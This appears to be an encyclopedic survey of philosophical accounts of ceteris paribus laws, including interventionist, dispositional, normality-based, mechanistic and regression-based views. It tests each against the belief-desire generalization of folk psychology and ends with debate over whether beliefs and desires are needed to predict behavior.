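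Circularity is a less serious threat than they suggest, because some kinds of relevance do not depend on hedged laws. For example, a psychologist can find out whether people who want a beer go to the refrigerator more often than otherwise similar people who don't want one. But if statistics are enough to establish relevance, it is unclear what the hedged law adds. This became one of the main arguments of the 2002 paper.

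Pietroski and Rey's defenders can also bring in relevance through the notion of interference. Pietroski's later statement of the view, *Other Things Being Equal*, requires that "real interfering factors" explain the exceptions. People deliberately ignore these factors when they state the law. An artery that bursts in Tom's brain interferes with the process by which his desire would have led him to get up. Anna's healthy nose does not interfere with anything, because no process leads from wanting tea to sneezing.

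Strevens has developed this thought into an account of what a hedged causal generalization means. Scientists who propose one usually have a particular mechanism in mind, even if they know little about how it works. The generalization means that A helps to bring about B through this mechanism, and the hedge limits it to cases where nothing impedes the mechanism. Strevens recognized that it is not enough for *some* mechanism to connect A with B. One could build a machine that detects when Anna wants tea and blows pepper at her, but nobody who talks about thirst has that machine in mind.

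This seems to be the right diagnosis of the counterexamples, but it has a drawback. Strevens accepts that people who use a hedged generalization often do not know everything it excludes, because that depends on undiscovered facts about the mechanism. Much of the content of the sentence about beer would then depend on how Tom's brain works. Churchland suspected that no single mechanism in the brain corresponds to the way people talk about wanting and believing. If he was right, the generalization may have no definite content.

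### Are the laws of physics hedged too?

Some defenders of hedged laws are reassured by the thought that physics has hedges too. Earman, Roberts and Smith do not deny that physics textbooks contain many generalizations with exceptions, but they hold that in each of the usual examples, either physicists can replace the hedge with a definite condition or the generalization is not a law.

Lange's heated bar illustrates the first possibility. His list of disturbances, such as hammers and rigid jackets, seems endless only because it isn't stated in the terms of physics. A physicist can exclude them all by specifying that no external stresses act on the bar's boundary while it is heated. Earman and colleagues call a definite hedge of this kind "lazy".

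Kepler's statement that planets move in ellipses illustrates the second. Physicists derive it from Newton's laws together with the assumption that the sun and one planet are the only bodies present. That assumption is false and is not a law of nature, so the conclusion is not a law either, even if people call it one. Planets stray from their ellipses because other bodies are present. Many well-known formulas for how a system changes over time are also derived from laws together with assumptions that are not laws, and Earman and colleagues think that confusing these formulas with laws has made physics look more hedged than it is.

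Nancy Cartwright had given a subtler argument in 1983. The law of gravitation seems to misdescribe the motion of charged bodies, because electrical forces push them off the path that gravity alone would produce. Earman and colleagues reply that the law gives the size of a force, not a description of motion, and does not even contain a variable for time. Cartwright held that only the total force is real, not its components. But when a person stands on a scale, the scale measures the pull of gravity, although the total force on the person is about zero.

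Earman and Roberts claim only that theories such as Einstein's theory of gravitation, if true, contain strict laws, and that physicists who find an exception to a supposed fundamental law look for a better law instead of adding a hedge. Neither claim proves that the world has any strict laws. Cartwright thinks the world is too messy for them, and Earman and colleagues concede that it might be. But they see no way to infer from the world's complexity that it has no exceptionless regularities.

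### What Hempel's provisos were for

Hempel's paper on provisos had done much to spread the idea that physics is full of hedges. Fodor cited it in 1991 as a reason to doubt that there are any strict laws. Earman and Roberts think he and many others misread it.

Hempel divided a theory's vocabulary into terms that people understood before the theory, such as "position", and terms that the theory introduced, such as "force". To deduce where the two orbiting stars in his example will be next year, an astronomer needs the proviso about the total force on each star, as well as Newton's theory and the stars' past positions. Stating that proviso requires the theoretical term "force". Hempel inferred that a theory is not merely a device for getting from one set of observations to another, because its users must at some point make assumptions in its own theoretical terms.

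The proviso is a condition for applying Newton's laws in a certain way to these two stars, not for their truth. Hempel himself described a proviso as a clause that pertains to "some particular application of a given theory". Earman and colleagues add that astronomers use Newton's laws to calculate how weak a magnetic force has to be before they can safely ignore it. They could not do this if the laws were true only in the absence of magnetic forces.

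Silva finds this reading of Hempel persuasive, and it is hard to see how the text could support the other. But this reading removes an argument for hedged laws without providing one against them. Fodor's case for psychological laws, in particular, relied more on geology than on physics.

Earman and Roberts also tried to use Hempel's point to show that sciences other than physics have no strict laws. If the laws of physics imply nothing about observable events except under conditions stated in the language of physics, it seems that no generalization stated without that language can be a strict law. By 2002 Elliott Sober had convinced them that this argument was vulnerable, but they still thought something close to its conclusion was true of most of the special sciences.

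### Can anyone test a hedged law?

Earman and colleagues' main objection to hedged laws is that nobody can test them. In a 2004 passage that Silva quotes, Roberts repeated this objection and called the hedge an "escape clause" that lets people explain away any counterexample by claiming that something interfered. Earman and colleagues consider the lack of a satisfactory account of what hedged laws mean a lesser problem, because "other things being equal" may be a basic notion that nobody can define, and many meaningful expressions lack a good philosophical definition.

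The argument starts from the principle that one tests a hypothesis by deriving a prediction from it, usually with the help of other assumptions. Suppose Tom wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator. The hedged belief-desire generalization does not imply that he will try to get it, because something may interfere. It does not even imply that he probably will, since the hedge does not specify how often things interfere. To get a prediction, one must also assume that nothing is interfering in this case.

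Earman and colleagues then consider whether this assumption can be checked. If it can, the checkable condition can replace the hedge, which makes the generalization a strict law. If it cannot, the prediction rests on an untestable assumption, and a failed prediction will show nothing about the generalization.

The choice leaves out the most common situation, in which it is very likely, but not certain, that nothing is interfering. A neurologist may examine Tom and find no sign of a stroke, and Tom may have switched off his telephone and have nothing to do until morning. Nobody could make a complete list of such checks. But if Tom and a hundred others who had passed similar checks all stayed on their sofas, that would be strong evidence against the generalization, because testing a hypothesis rarely requires more certainty than these checks provide.

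Lange's defense is similar. He holds that scientists can recognize some failures as genuine counterexamples because the hedge plainly does not cover them. Earman and Roberts had worried in 1999 that such tacit understanding is too easy to adjust. Astrologers might say that, other things being equal, the time of a person's birth determines their character, and that only a trained astrologer can tell when other things are equal. A whole community of scientists could change its mind in the same way about what counts as interference without anybody noticing. Experimenters can reduce this danger by writing down in advance which excuses they will accept, even if the list is incomplete.

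Glymour, in *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, replied that investigators can verify or refute at least some hedged claims "in the limit". They may change their verdict as evidence comes in, but they eventually settle on the right one, even if they never know for certain that they have. This standard is weaker than the one Earman and colleagues had in mind, though it may be more realistic.

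Their best reply is that all these tests are tests of something else. Suppose that researchers establish two things:

- (a) In a large population, people who want something and believe that they know how to get it usually try to get it.
- (b) Most of those who do not try have had strokes, been distracted, wanted something else more, and so on.

Both claims are informative, and neither contains an open hedge. Earman and colleagues ask what anyone would add by also saying that people try to get what they want, other things being equal. The addition yields no new predictions, and they argue that it is not needed even for counterfactuals. For example, if the water in a certain cup had come from the Atlantic, it would have been salty. Justifying this claim requires no law of nature about the Atlantic, only the facts that nearly all samples from the Atlantic are salty, that nearly all the exceptions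 have been purified, and that nobody has purified the water in the cup.

The example supports them less than it seems to. Suppose that nearly all the coins in Tom's pocket are from the 1990s, and that he can explain the exceptions, which he got as change this morning. It does not follow that if a coin minted in 2015 had been in his pocket, it would have been from the 1990s. Claims (a) and (b) have the same form in both cases, but only the Atlantic affects what is in it. People accept the counterfactual about the water because they know that seawater contains dissolved salt, and that fresh water mixed into it would become salty too. Likewise, if Tom had thought that the beer was in the cellar, he would have gone there, because his beliefs affect where he goes. This is more than a statistic with a list of explained exceptions, though that does not settle whether it is a law.

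### Psychology without laws

Pietroski and Rey challenged anyone who denied that the special sciences have laws to show how those sciences could still explain things. Earman and Roberts took up the challenge. They took their example from political sociology, where Jeffery Paige had studied agrarian societies between 1948 and 1970. Silva lists some of Paige's findings, among them that plantations, whose owners depend on capital and whose workers earn wages, encourage collective action and labor reforms. Paige also looked at factors that could disturb such connections, such as urban political parties and the tendency of unrest to spread. According to Earman and Roberts, results of this kind have roughly the following form:

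*In population H, P is positively correlated with S across all subpopulations that are alike with respect to V₁, …, Vₙ.*

In Paige's case, P is how politically active the cultivators are, S describes their economic relations with those who do not cultivate the land, and the Vs are the other factors. The statement is limited to one population and one period, so it is not a law. But it is definite and testable, and it can help explain why a particular revolt happened. A psychologist could establish something similar about wanting and doing, for instance that among adults who are equally tired and have equally pressing plans, those who want a drink more are more likely to get up for one.

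They also set three requirements for a generalization with exceptions to count as a "near-law". Scientists in the field must be unable to produce violations of it systematically, it must be at least approximately true under some conditions, and those conditions must hold in most of the cases to which people intend to apply it. The second law of thermodynamics, which states that the entropy of a closed system does not decrease, qualifies. Statistical mechanics gives a precise sense in which noticeable exceptions to it are extraordinarily rare.

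The belief-desire generalization does not do as well. An experimenter who telephones people at the right moment may be able to make them forget what they wanted repeatedly, which would violate the first requirement unless the generalization is limited to people who keep their desire in mind. No one has a definite way to count "most of the cases" in which people want things, either. Earman and Roberts thought that a sketch of how psychology reduces to neuroscience might eventually supply one. Until then, they considered a hedged law part of a work in progress, a sign that researchers have found something roughly right and hope to find something exact nearby. They compared it with Michael Faraday's imaginative remarks about lines of force, which helped lead physicists to the laws of electromagnetism but were not themselves such laws.

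The comparison suits a young science better than it suits folk psychology. People have relied on the belief-desire generalization for thousands of years, and hardly any have regarded it as a provisional version of something more exact.

In 2002 Earman and colleagues added an account of what people do when they assert hedged laws, under the slogan "CP law-statements without CP laws". On their view, when an oncologist says that, other things being equal, smoking causes cancer, the sentence states no fact. But the oncologist can add that smokers get lung cancer more often than nonsmokers, and that compounds in tobacco smoke turn normal cells cancerous in the laboratory. The hedged sentence may be shorthand for this information. Or it may report that such information exists while also expressing a commitment to explaining cancer by smoking, much as someone who says "It is raining" conveys that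 they believe it without asserting that they do.

Earman and colleagues prefer not to choose between these accounts, but they mention an advantage of the second. If the oncologist discovered that something else causes people both to smoke and to get cancer, she would withdraw the sentence about smoking but still accept all the statistics. This is a serious problem for the idea that the sentence is shorthand for the statistics, since nobody can reject an abbreviation and keep what it abbreviates. It is also awkward for the second account. She would have learned that smoking does not cause cancer in the way she thought, which looks like discovering that her sentence was false, so the sentence seems to have been a causal claim all along.

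The same is true of Tom. If researchers found that a brain state produces both his desire for beer and his walk to the refrigerator, and that the desire has no influence on the walk, people could still predict his movements from his wants. But they would have to stop saying that he went because he wanted a beer. Earman and colleagues admitted that "the way ahead is not clear" for anyone who wants to explain actions without laws, and they welcomed Woodward's attempt to analyze such causal claims without any hedge.

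## Accounts that replace the open-ended exception clause, 1999 to 2026

### Changing what Tom believes

James Woodward analyzes causal claims without a hedge by starting from how people use causal knowledge. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), he argues that an explanation identifies something one could in principle change to change the thing explained. A generalization can therefore explain without being a law, as long as it would still hold if someone changed its antecedent variable in the right way. Woodward calls this property invariance and the right kind of change an intervention.

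Suppose that doctors want to know whether a drug cures a disease. If they give it only to their healthier patients, or if patients recover because they are pleased to have been chosen, the trial reveals nothing about the drug. Woodward's definition excludes both errors. Slightly simplified, a process I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if

1. I changes the value of X, and nothing else is responsible for that change;
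2. according to the generalization under test, the change in X will change Y;
3. I changes Y, if at all, only through X;
4. I is not correlated with other causes of Y, apart from those on the path that leads from I through X to Y.

In Tom's case, let X be where he believes the beer is and Y where he goes to get it. His sister can intervene on X by telling him, falsely, that she has moved the beer to the cellar. Dragging him there to look would also change his belief, but it would not be an intervention, because it moves Tom directly and so violates condition 3.

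Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock call a generalization Y = f(X) invariant if Y takes the value f gives when interventions set X to each of at least two values. "Tom goes where he believes the beer is" passes if he would go to the refrigerator when his sister has convinced him the beer is there, and to the cellar when she has convinced him it is in the cellar. The test includes no condition about strokes. A stroke changes the background rather than what Tom believes or wants, so it limits the conditions in which the generalization holds without making it useless for explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward takes the same view of economics. Drugs or brain surgery could make selfish traders act against their own interests, but economists mostly care whether their principles hold when people's information, beliefs and incentives change.

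The belief-desire generalization would fail this test if changing people's beliefs and desires did not change their actions in the way it predicts. Psychologists have done experiments on this question. The test also separates causes from signs. Falling air pressure causes both storms and low barometer readings, so the readings predict storms. But if someone nails the needle to a randomly chosen position, the readings no longer predict storms. In the same way, if a brain state produced both Tom's desire for beer and his walk to the refrigerator, changing the desire alone would not affect the walk.

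The claim that people who want tea sneeze fails the minimal invariance test, because salty peanuts would make Anna want tea without making her sneeze. The claim that looking to the right leads to seeing a kangaroo fails in Salzburg, but it passes for a woman with a kangaroo enclosure on her right, because what she sees depends on where she looks. That verdict seems correct for her, but it shows how little the test demands. Lange objected in 2009 that invariance in this sense is too weak to separate laws from accidents.

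A realist who wants only to show that desires cause actions can accept all this, but it offers less to one who wants a psychological law. Woodward and Hitchcock (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, reject the view that every successful explanation appeals to laws. The companion paper, Hitchcock and Woodward's *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, lists "Bob lashed out at Tom because he was angry" among genuine but shallow explanations. *Ceteris paribus conditions and the interventionist account of causality* tries to reconcile the two positions by counting causal claims as laws if they are explanatorily deep, but explanations like the one about Bob would not qualify. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, objects that early versions of the interventionist account show only that psychological explanations are relevant, not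 that they are ever better than physical ones.

It may also be impossible to intervene on a belief at all. Tom's sister cannot change his belief without changing his brain, and if the change in his brain counts as a separate cause of his walk, condition 3 fails. Woodward (2008), in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*, uses the same framework to discuss this kind of worry, the exclusion problem that Loewer described. The most natural answer is that the brain state realizing a belief is not a separate route to the action, since nobody could have the belief without some such state. *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance* argues that beliefs and desires can be causes in Woodward's sense even if, as Dennett thinks, they are not necessarily states of the brain. If that is right, showing that beliefs are causes in this sense does not decide between Dennett's view and a stronger realism.

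### Which disturbances matter

Marc Lange keeps both the hedge and the word "law". In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (2002), he contrasts a scientist's hedge with the excuses of a runner called Jones. Jones says he can run a four-minute mile, other things being equal, and explains that he means except on a muddy track, or when he has hurt his leg, or something like that. He then fails on a good track and in good health, and blames the race's date, the third Sunday in March. A date has nothing relevant in common with mud or an injured leg, so Jones's claim no longer commits him to anything. The same would be true of someone who blamed the date for Tom's staying on the sofa.

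Earman and Roberts had worried that scientists could quietly change what counts as interference. Lange replies that exact wording does not prevent this. Chemists hold that a compound contains its elements in fixed proportions by mass, unless it is like ruby or like the long-chain molecule polyoxyethylene. They could write "unless it is a network solid or a polymer". But DNA is strictly neither, although its proportions vary for much the same reasons, so chemists would still have to compare it with the earlier cases.

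Lange's most useful idea is that the hedge needs to cover only disturbances that are frequent enough, and large enough in their effects, to make the law unreliable for its intended purposes. A law can therefore have exceptions that its hedge does not cover. The scientists who discovered Boyle's law, that the pressure of a gas varies inversely with its volume, did not know that the size of the molecules and the forces between them cause small deviations. They still understood the law, because it was accurate enough for their experiments. In Tom's case, the hedge has to cover having to drive and being tired, because both are common. Strokes are rare enough to ignore when guessing who will fetch a beer, so the hedge does not have to anticipate Tom's stroke, and the stroke is no reason to give up the law.

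Lange uses stability to distinguish such laws from handy rules of thumb. A set of truths that includes all its own logical consequences is stable if its members would all still have held under any supposition consistent with the set. The laws of nature, taken together, are stable, but accidents make a set unstable. Suppose a set includes the accident that all the wires on a table are copper, but not the accident that all the pears on a certain tree are ripe. The supposition that either some wire had not been copper or some pear had not been ripe is consistent with this set. But there is no general reason to think that, in that case, all the wires would still have been copper and some pear would not have been ripe, so the set is not stable.

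For a special science, Lange relaxes this in two ways. The members of the set need only be reliable, and only suppositions of interest to that science count. His example is the area law of island biogeography,

S = cAᶻ,

where S is the number of species of some group on an island, A is the island's area, and c and z are constants for that group and those islands. The law might have failed if the earth had lacked a magnetic field, since cosmic rays might have prevented life, but biogeographers do not study that possibility. On the other hand, it would still have held if birds had organs that slightly weakened the pull of gravity, although this would violate a law of physics. Lange concludes that the laws of a special science can have a kind of necessity that they do not get from physics.

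The belief-desire generalization looks similar. It would presumably still have held if Tom had grown up in Peru, or if nerves had worked by a different physical process. It would be refuted if people often failed to act on their wants and beliefs without any recognized disturbance. The tea and kangaroo sentences do not qualify, because anyone who relied on them would nearly always be wrong.

One difficulty for Lange's account is that biogeographers have fairly definite purposes, while parents, advertisers and juries use folk psychology for different purposes. A rule reliable enough for guessing who will fetch a beer may not be reliable enough for convicting someone of murder, so the generalization could be a law for some purposes and not for others. Another problem, for the realist, is that a rule can be reliable without being true, so someone who regards talk of beliefs as only a useful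 device could accept everything Lange requires.

### Tendencies and forces

John Stuart Mill denied in 1836 that laws have exceptions. He thought the law of falling bodies is that heavy bodies *tend* to fall, so a rising balloon does not violate it. Cartwright revived this idea, arguing that scientists study a factor in isolation and then use what they learn to explain complicated cases, which makes sense only if the factor has the same capacity in both settings.

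On Andreas Hüttemann's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a hedged law is true if things of the relevant kind have the disposition it ascribes to them. The claim about Tom becomes the claim that people who want a beer and believe there is one in the refrigerator are disposed to try to get it. This needs no hedge, because Tom can have the disposition without acting on it. Alexander Bird keeps the hedge for every law above fundamental physics. He thinks laws follow from the essential dispositions of things, but other factors can remove a nonfundamental disposition before it takes effect, or block its effect.

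Earman and Roberts object that a tendency explains little if nobody knows whether it will prevail. Physicists can answer this because they have a rule for adding forces, so they can work out the path of a particle subject to both gravity and an electric force. Folk psychology has only the rough rule that the stronger desire wins. Lipton, who favored a dispositional account himself, recognized that the old dilemma returns, because one has to specify the conditions under which a disposition shows itself, and the hedge was supposed to cover those conditions.

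The same gap makes the account hard to refute. Someone could claim that wanting tea gives everyone a slight tendency to sneeze, but that something else always outweighs it. To exclude such claims, the account has to require that a tendency make some difference on average, even if other factors usually outweigh it. The tea and kangaroo sentences then fail, and the belief-desire generalization would fail too if wanting a beer made no difference to how often people got one.

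Rupert raises an objection that matters more to the realist. If producing a certain effect in certain conditions is part of what a disposition is, then the disposition necessarily produces that effect in those conditions. Explaining the effect by the disposition then repeats the mistake of Molière's doctor, who said that opium puts people to sleep by its "dormitive power", and the generalization is again open to the charge that it is analytic. The objection has less force if wanting a beer involves the disposition as a matter of fact and not by definition, because somebody then had to discover the connection.

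Rupert avoids the problem by making psychological forces distinct from the desires that produce them, and he argues that his account is also simpler. Suppose that four states bear on whether Tom gets up: his thirst, his tiredness, his concern for his license and his interest in the television. Rupert needs four laws to connect the states with their forces, and a law of combination that covers the 15 possible combinations of one or more forces, which makes 19 facts. On the dispositional account, each state must contain its effect alone and with every combination of the other three, which makes eight facts per state and 32 in all. But the larger number results mostly from counting the same outcomes repeatedly. The joint effect of all four states, for example, is counted four times.

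To test his account, Rupert proposes setting up situations in which only one psychological state is relevant, doing the same for a second state, and then combining the two to see their joint effect. Stable results would support the account, while finding that an isolated desire regularly had no effect would count against the belief-desire generalization. The tea sentence would fail the test, because wanting tea on its own never produces a sneeze. However, isolating a desire is hard, because even fetching a beer requires beliefs about doors and corridors.

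Rupert also accepts that when an angry man slams down a telephone and it breaks, his anger causes the slamming but not the breaking, which has only physical causes. On this view, Tom's desire can cause him to fetch a bottle, but if he drops it, his desire doesn't cause the puddle on the floor. This is awkward for a realist, because people usually want things in order to change the physical world.

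### What normally happens

Gerhard Schurz, who had shown how little Pietroski and Rey's conditions exclude, proposed that outside physics "other things being equal, As are Bs" means that As are *normally* Bs. He held that this implies most As are Bs, so one can test it by counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "People's actions are normally goal-oriented" as the corresponding version of the belief-desire generalization.

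Schurz supports the step from "normally" to "most" with an evolutionary argument. Living things survive by keeping themselves within a certain range of states and correcting disturbances. If they were outside that range most of the time, they would have died out. This is plausible for body temperature, but it does not hold for everything that organisms have evolved to do. Strevens mentions that sperm fertilize eggs, though very few do. The argument is also weaker for desires. Natural selection requires animals to mostly do what keeps them and their offspring alive, but it does not require them to do so by acting on beliefs about how best to get what they want.

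Schurz's account does answer Fischer Servi's earlier question about what an ideal person who wants something would be like, by analogy with an ideal gas. His account doesn't need an ideal person. Astronomers get an ideal planet by leaving things out, but a normal bird is a real bird, with all the complexity that enables it to fly. Similarly, a normal person who wants a beer is someone whose brain works as human brains usually do.

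Wolfgang Spohn reads the hedge as "other things being normal", where normal conditions are those that a rational thinker expects, or at least does not rule out. He gives each possible situation a rank. In situations of rank 0, Tom wants a beer and gets up. If he has to drive and stays put, the situation might have rank 1. If he has to drive but gets up anyway because the beer is alcohol-free, it might have rank 2. The generalization is about the situations of rank 0. Spohn thinks the rules of folk psychology normally apply, and that "this is why they are such tremendously useful common knowledge".

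Both accounts lead to the same logic, which lets one add a condition to a generalization if that condition normally holds in the cases the generalization covers. Suppose that of 100 people who want a beer, 95 get up and 90 are thirsty. Even if all five who stay put are thirsty, 85 of the 90 thirsty people get up, or about 94 percent. So one can safely infer that thirsty people who want a beer normally get up. The logic does not allow the same inference about people in red hats, because few people who want a beer wear them. Some earlier logics had the same limitation.

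Schurz's version would be false if most people did not try to get what they wanted in the way they thought best. It would count against Spohn's version if people kept failing to do so in circumstances that the observer had regarded as normal beforehand. On both versions the tea and kangaroo sentences are plainly false. But "people who want tea normally do not sneeze" and "people who want tea normally have two ears" are true, even though wanting tea has nothing to do with either. One can fix this by claiming that a stronger desire normally makes the action more likely when other factors stay the same. Without this comparison, the generalization could be true even if desires caused nothing. Another problem with Spohn's version is that what counts as normal depends on somebody's expectations.

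### A mechanism that nobody needs to understand

Strevens turns the idea that a hedge points to a mechanism into exact truth conditions. "Other things being equal, in conditions Z, Fs are G" means:

*When conditions O hold, then by way of the target mechanism M, conditions Z and the property F bring about G.*

M is the mechanism that the speakers have in mind, and O is the smallest set of conditions guaranteeing that M has what it needs to operate, that nothing interferes with it, and that nothing undoes its effect. Strevens uses the term "opaque" for the part of this content that the speakers do not know.

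Strevens illustrates this with an imaginary case. Biologists find some otherwise ordinary gray ravens and conclude that not all ravens are naturally black. Decades later, other biologists discover that an industrial pollutant had blocked the development of their black color. Strevens thinks they would say that the gray ravens had never been counterexamples, even though nobody could have mentioned the pollutant when the birds were first found. He compares this with the word "gold", which refers to the element with atomic number 79 even when the speaker knows no chemistry.

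Speakers can pick out a mechanism they do not understand by pointing to examples. In the early twentieth century the astronomer Henrietta Leavitt found that certain stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud were brighter the more slowly they pulsed. She conjectured that stars with the same pattern in our galaxy would fit the same relation. Her hypothesis was about whatever made the original stars vary, which nobody knew then. Strevens counts two stars as sharing a mechanism if their variation has the same causal explanation.

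People could refer in the same way to whatever mechanism leads from wants and beliefs to actions when Anna catches her train or Tom fetches his beer on an ordinary evening. This answers an objection to Fodor, that people who know no neurology cannot mean by "other things being equal" what a neurologist would put in its place. On Strevens's account, they can mean this without knowing the neurological details. His account excludes the tea and kangaroo sentences because nobody has such a mechanism in mind for them.

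A hedged sentence can still be false. Many economists once believed that higher inflation brings lower unemployment, but in the 1970s both rose together. One mechanism makes the claim true as long as people's expectations about inflation stay constant. But the economists were talking about the mechanisms that actually drove postwar economies, in which expectations changed easily, so their claim was false. Likewise, the belief-desire generalization would be false if the mechanism at work in ordinary cases, running without interference, often led people to do something other than what they thought would get them what they wanted.

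It could also fail because there is no such mechanism. Strevens discusses the Victorian diagnosis of "hysteria", which doctors applied to women with many unrelated complaints. The hypothesis that hysteria causes insomnia has no target mechanism, so it has a hole in its truth conditions and is defective rather than false. If Churchland was right about the brain, the belief-desire generalization is defective in the same way. If there are instead several mechanisms, as there are two main types of diabetes, the generalization would be imprecise but still usable.

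The realist therefore has to wait for neuroscience, but the risk is smaller than it may seem, because Strevens allows the use of several theories of explanation, including Woodward's, to decide when two mechanisms are the same. On these theories, differences between brains that do not affect the action do not make the mechanisms different.

### The conditions in a regression model

In *The epistemology of hedged laws*, Robert Kowalenko (2011) proposes a hedge that can be written out in full. One of the paper's examples from nutrition is a study in which women who ate at least five ounces of nuts a week had a 34 percent lower risk of coronary heart disease, after the researchers adjusted for age, smoking, weight and other factors. Kowalenko argues that in "other things being equal, eating nuts lowers the risk", the other things are just the factors the researchers adjusted for.

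Kowalenko (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus-Laws: A Naturalistic Account*, develops the proposal with studies of smoking during pregnancy. These studies used multivariate regression, a method that fits an equation of the form

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₚXₚ + e

to the data. Here Y is a measure of how freely a newborn breathes, X₁ is the number of cigarettes the mother smoked per day, the other Xs are factors such as the baby's age and weight, and e is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient β₁ gives the expected change in Y for each additional daily cigarette when the other Xs stay the same. The estimate was −0.0021, on a scale where typical values were between 0.3 and 0.4.

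On Kowalenko's account, the hedged generalization "other things being equal, F leads to G" is a law if it meets two requirements. First, much as in Fodor's definition, some condition C must complete F, so that F and C together always lead to G. Second, an appropriate regression model of the evidence must determine what C is. The second requirement excludes the bad examples. To save the claim that people who want tea sneeze, one would have to add factors to the model that supposedly hide the connection, and there is no independent evidence for any of them. The kangaroo sentence fails for the same reason.

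Kowalenko explicitly excludes everyday claims like the belief-desire generalization, but the account might be extended to them. Psychologists could record how much people want a drink, how sure they are of where to find one, how tired they are, whether they have to drive, and how often they get up. The hedge would then cover only tiredness and driving. The generalization would be refuted if the coefficient for wanting a drink were close to zero.

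The extension has two problems. First, the model includes the term *e* because people with the same values for every X still differ in what they do, so a regression supports a claim about averages, not an exceptionless one. Second, Kowalenko holds that a hedge implies that the omitted factors are irrelevant, as far as the evidence goes. But everyone knows that strokes are relevant to whether Tom gets up, even if no psychologist includes them in the model.

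Kowalenko also admits having no satisfactory solution to another problem. The three studies of smoking adjusted for different factors, so their hedges differ in content, and it is unclear how the studies can all support the single claim that smoking during pregnancy harms babies' lungs. In the same way, two psychologists with different lists of factors would mean different things by the belief-desire generalization. The stranger who met Fodor at the airport in Arizona had no list. A realist who accepts this account can have precise local laws but not the general one that people have relied on for thousands of years.

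| Account | What the generalization means | What would refute it | Tea and kangaroo sentences | Main cost to the realist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodward and Hitchcock | Changing people's beliefs or desires would change their actions as stated | Actions do not follow such changes | Excluded, except where the antecedent really makes the difference | An explanation, but no law |
| Lange | Inferring action from belief and desire is reliable for everyday purposes, and would have been in other circumstances of interest | Frequent failures without a recognized disturbance | Excluded | A law need only be reliable, not true |
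| Hüttemann, Bird | Belief and desire dispose people to act | The supposed disposition makes no difference, even on average | Excluded only if a disposition must make some difference | The law may be true by definition |
| Rupert | Each desire and belief always exerts the same force | Isolated desires have no stable effect | Excluded if forces can be isolated | Desires have no purely physical effects |
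| Schurz | Most people act on their beliefs and desires | Most people do not | Excluded, but irrelevant truths pass | Desires need not cause anything |
| Spohn | People act on them in conditions that one considers normal | Repeated failures in such conditions | Excluded, but irrelevant truths pass | Normality depends on expectations |
| Strevens | A certain mechanism, if unimpeded, leads from belief and desire to action | The mechanism does something else, or does not exist | Excluded | The content depends on unknown facts about the brain |
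| Kowalenko, extended to folk psychology | Desire predicts action when listed factors stay the same | A coefficient close to zero | Excluded | Many local laws, no general one |

### Generics and best systems

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised in February 2024, also covers newer approaches. Bernhard Nickel has connected hedged laws with what linguists call generics, sentences such as "Ravens are black" that generalize without "all" or "most". This fits everyday speech, since people say "people try to get what they want" without a hedge. Other philosophers have distinguished several ways a generalization can fail to be universal. It may describe an idealized case or a statistical tendency, or it may depend on background conditions that can change.

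Tom's exceptions are similarly mixed. When he has to drive, one desire outweighs another, and dispositional accounts describe that kind of case well. A stroke damages the mechanism itself, which Strevens or Lange can deal with more easily. Perhaps philosophers have had so much trouble finding a single meaning for the hedge because people use it for several kinds of exception at once.

A larger body of recent work starts from Lewis's theory of laws. Lewis held that the laws are the general statements in the best system, the description of the world that best combines simplicity with information. He required this system to use the vocabulary of fundamental physics. Markus Schrenk drops this requirement, as do Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen, so that biology or psychology can have its own best system. Siegfried Jaag and Christian Loew argued in 2020 that invariance matters only to the extent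 that it makes a law useful to limited creatures like humans. In 2022 Isaac Wilhelm proposed that ease of calculation should count too.

The belief-desire generalization does well by these standards. It is short, it covers a great deal of behavior, and people can apply it in seconds. The tea and kangaroo sentences would make a system longer and less accurate. An eliminativist would object to the vocabulary, because a system stated in terms of wanting and believing assumes that those words describe something. But if usefulness decides what counts as a law, the generalization could also be replaced without a single counterexample, by another description of people that is as easy to use and predicts their behavior better.

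## How well beliefs and desires predict what people do

Fodor inferred from the frequent success of folk psychology's predictions that it is largely true. Christopher Gauker accepts that people often predict one another correctly, but he doubts that they need to attribute beliefs and desires to do it. In a post on an online philosophy forum, *Is folk psychology predictive?*, he describes other methods. One is induction. People look both ways before they cross a street, so we can predict that the man at the curb will too. Another is to rely on a person's skills, as when we predict that a good chess player will take an exposed rook. Gauker counts language as a skill, so he can also predict that someone who has agreed to come to his office at ten tomorrow will be there.

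He then asked for one real-life anecdote in which someone predicted another person's behavior, not by luck, and could not have done so without attributing beliefs and desires. Hermia does not qualify because she is fictional, and neither does the stranger at the airport in Arizona, since Fodor had told the stranger which flight he would take. Explaining a correctly predicted action afterwards in terms of beliefs and desires is not enough either, because this does not show that the prediction depended on them.

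Gauker is not an eliminativist. In *Words Without Meaning*, a review of Gauker's book of the same name, Weatherson (2003) explains that Gauker gives talk of beliefs a different function. On this view, to say that Harry believes tech stocks are good investments is to say, on Harry's behalf, that they are. Van Cleave and Gauker, in *Linguistic Practice and False-belief Tasks*, similarly treat talk of desires as an extension of the practice of giving commands. Weatherson doubts that this approach works for desires, because someone who says that Brian wants to play for the Red Sox is not issuing a command or making a request on Brian's behalf.

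### Replies to Gauker

Gauker's test is hard to pass, because almost any prediction could have been made on some other basis. Someone who reads the time from a clock is relying on the clock, even if she could have judged the time from the height of the sun. Still, if induction would have worked as well, successful predictions are no evidence for a law about beliefs and desires in particular.

Gauker's alternatives depend on beliefs and desires more than they seem to. A good chess player will leave the rook alone if she is letting her young son win or if she has not noticed it. To predict this, one has to consider what she wants and what she has seen. Gauker could answer that the prediction relies on experience of how parents play against their children. A better test is therefore a situation that is new to the predictor, preferably one in which the other person is mistaken.

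Military deception provides real examples of predicting what people will do from their beliefs and desires. In 1944 the Allies planned to land in Normandy and wanted the German Fifteenth Army to stay near Calais. They invented an army group in southeast England, gave it dummy landing craft and radio traffic, and had double agents report on it. They expected German commanders to believe that the main attack would come at Calais and to keep troops there because they wanted to defeat it. Much of the Fifteenth Army stayed near Calais for weeks after the landings.

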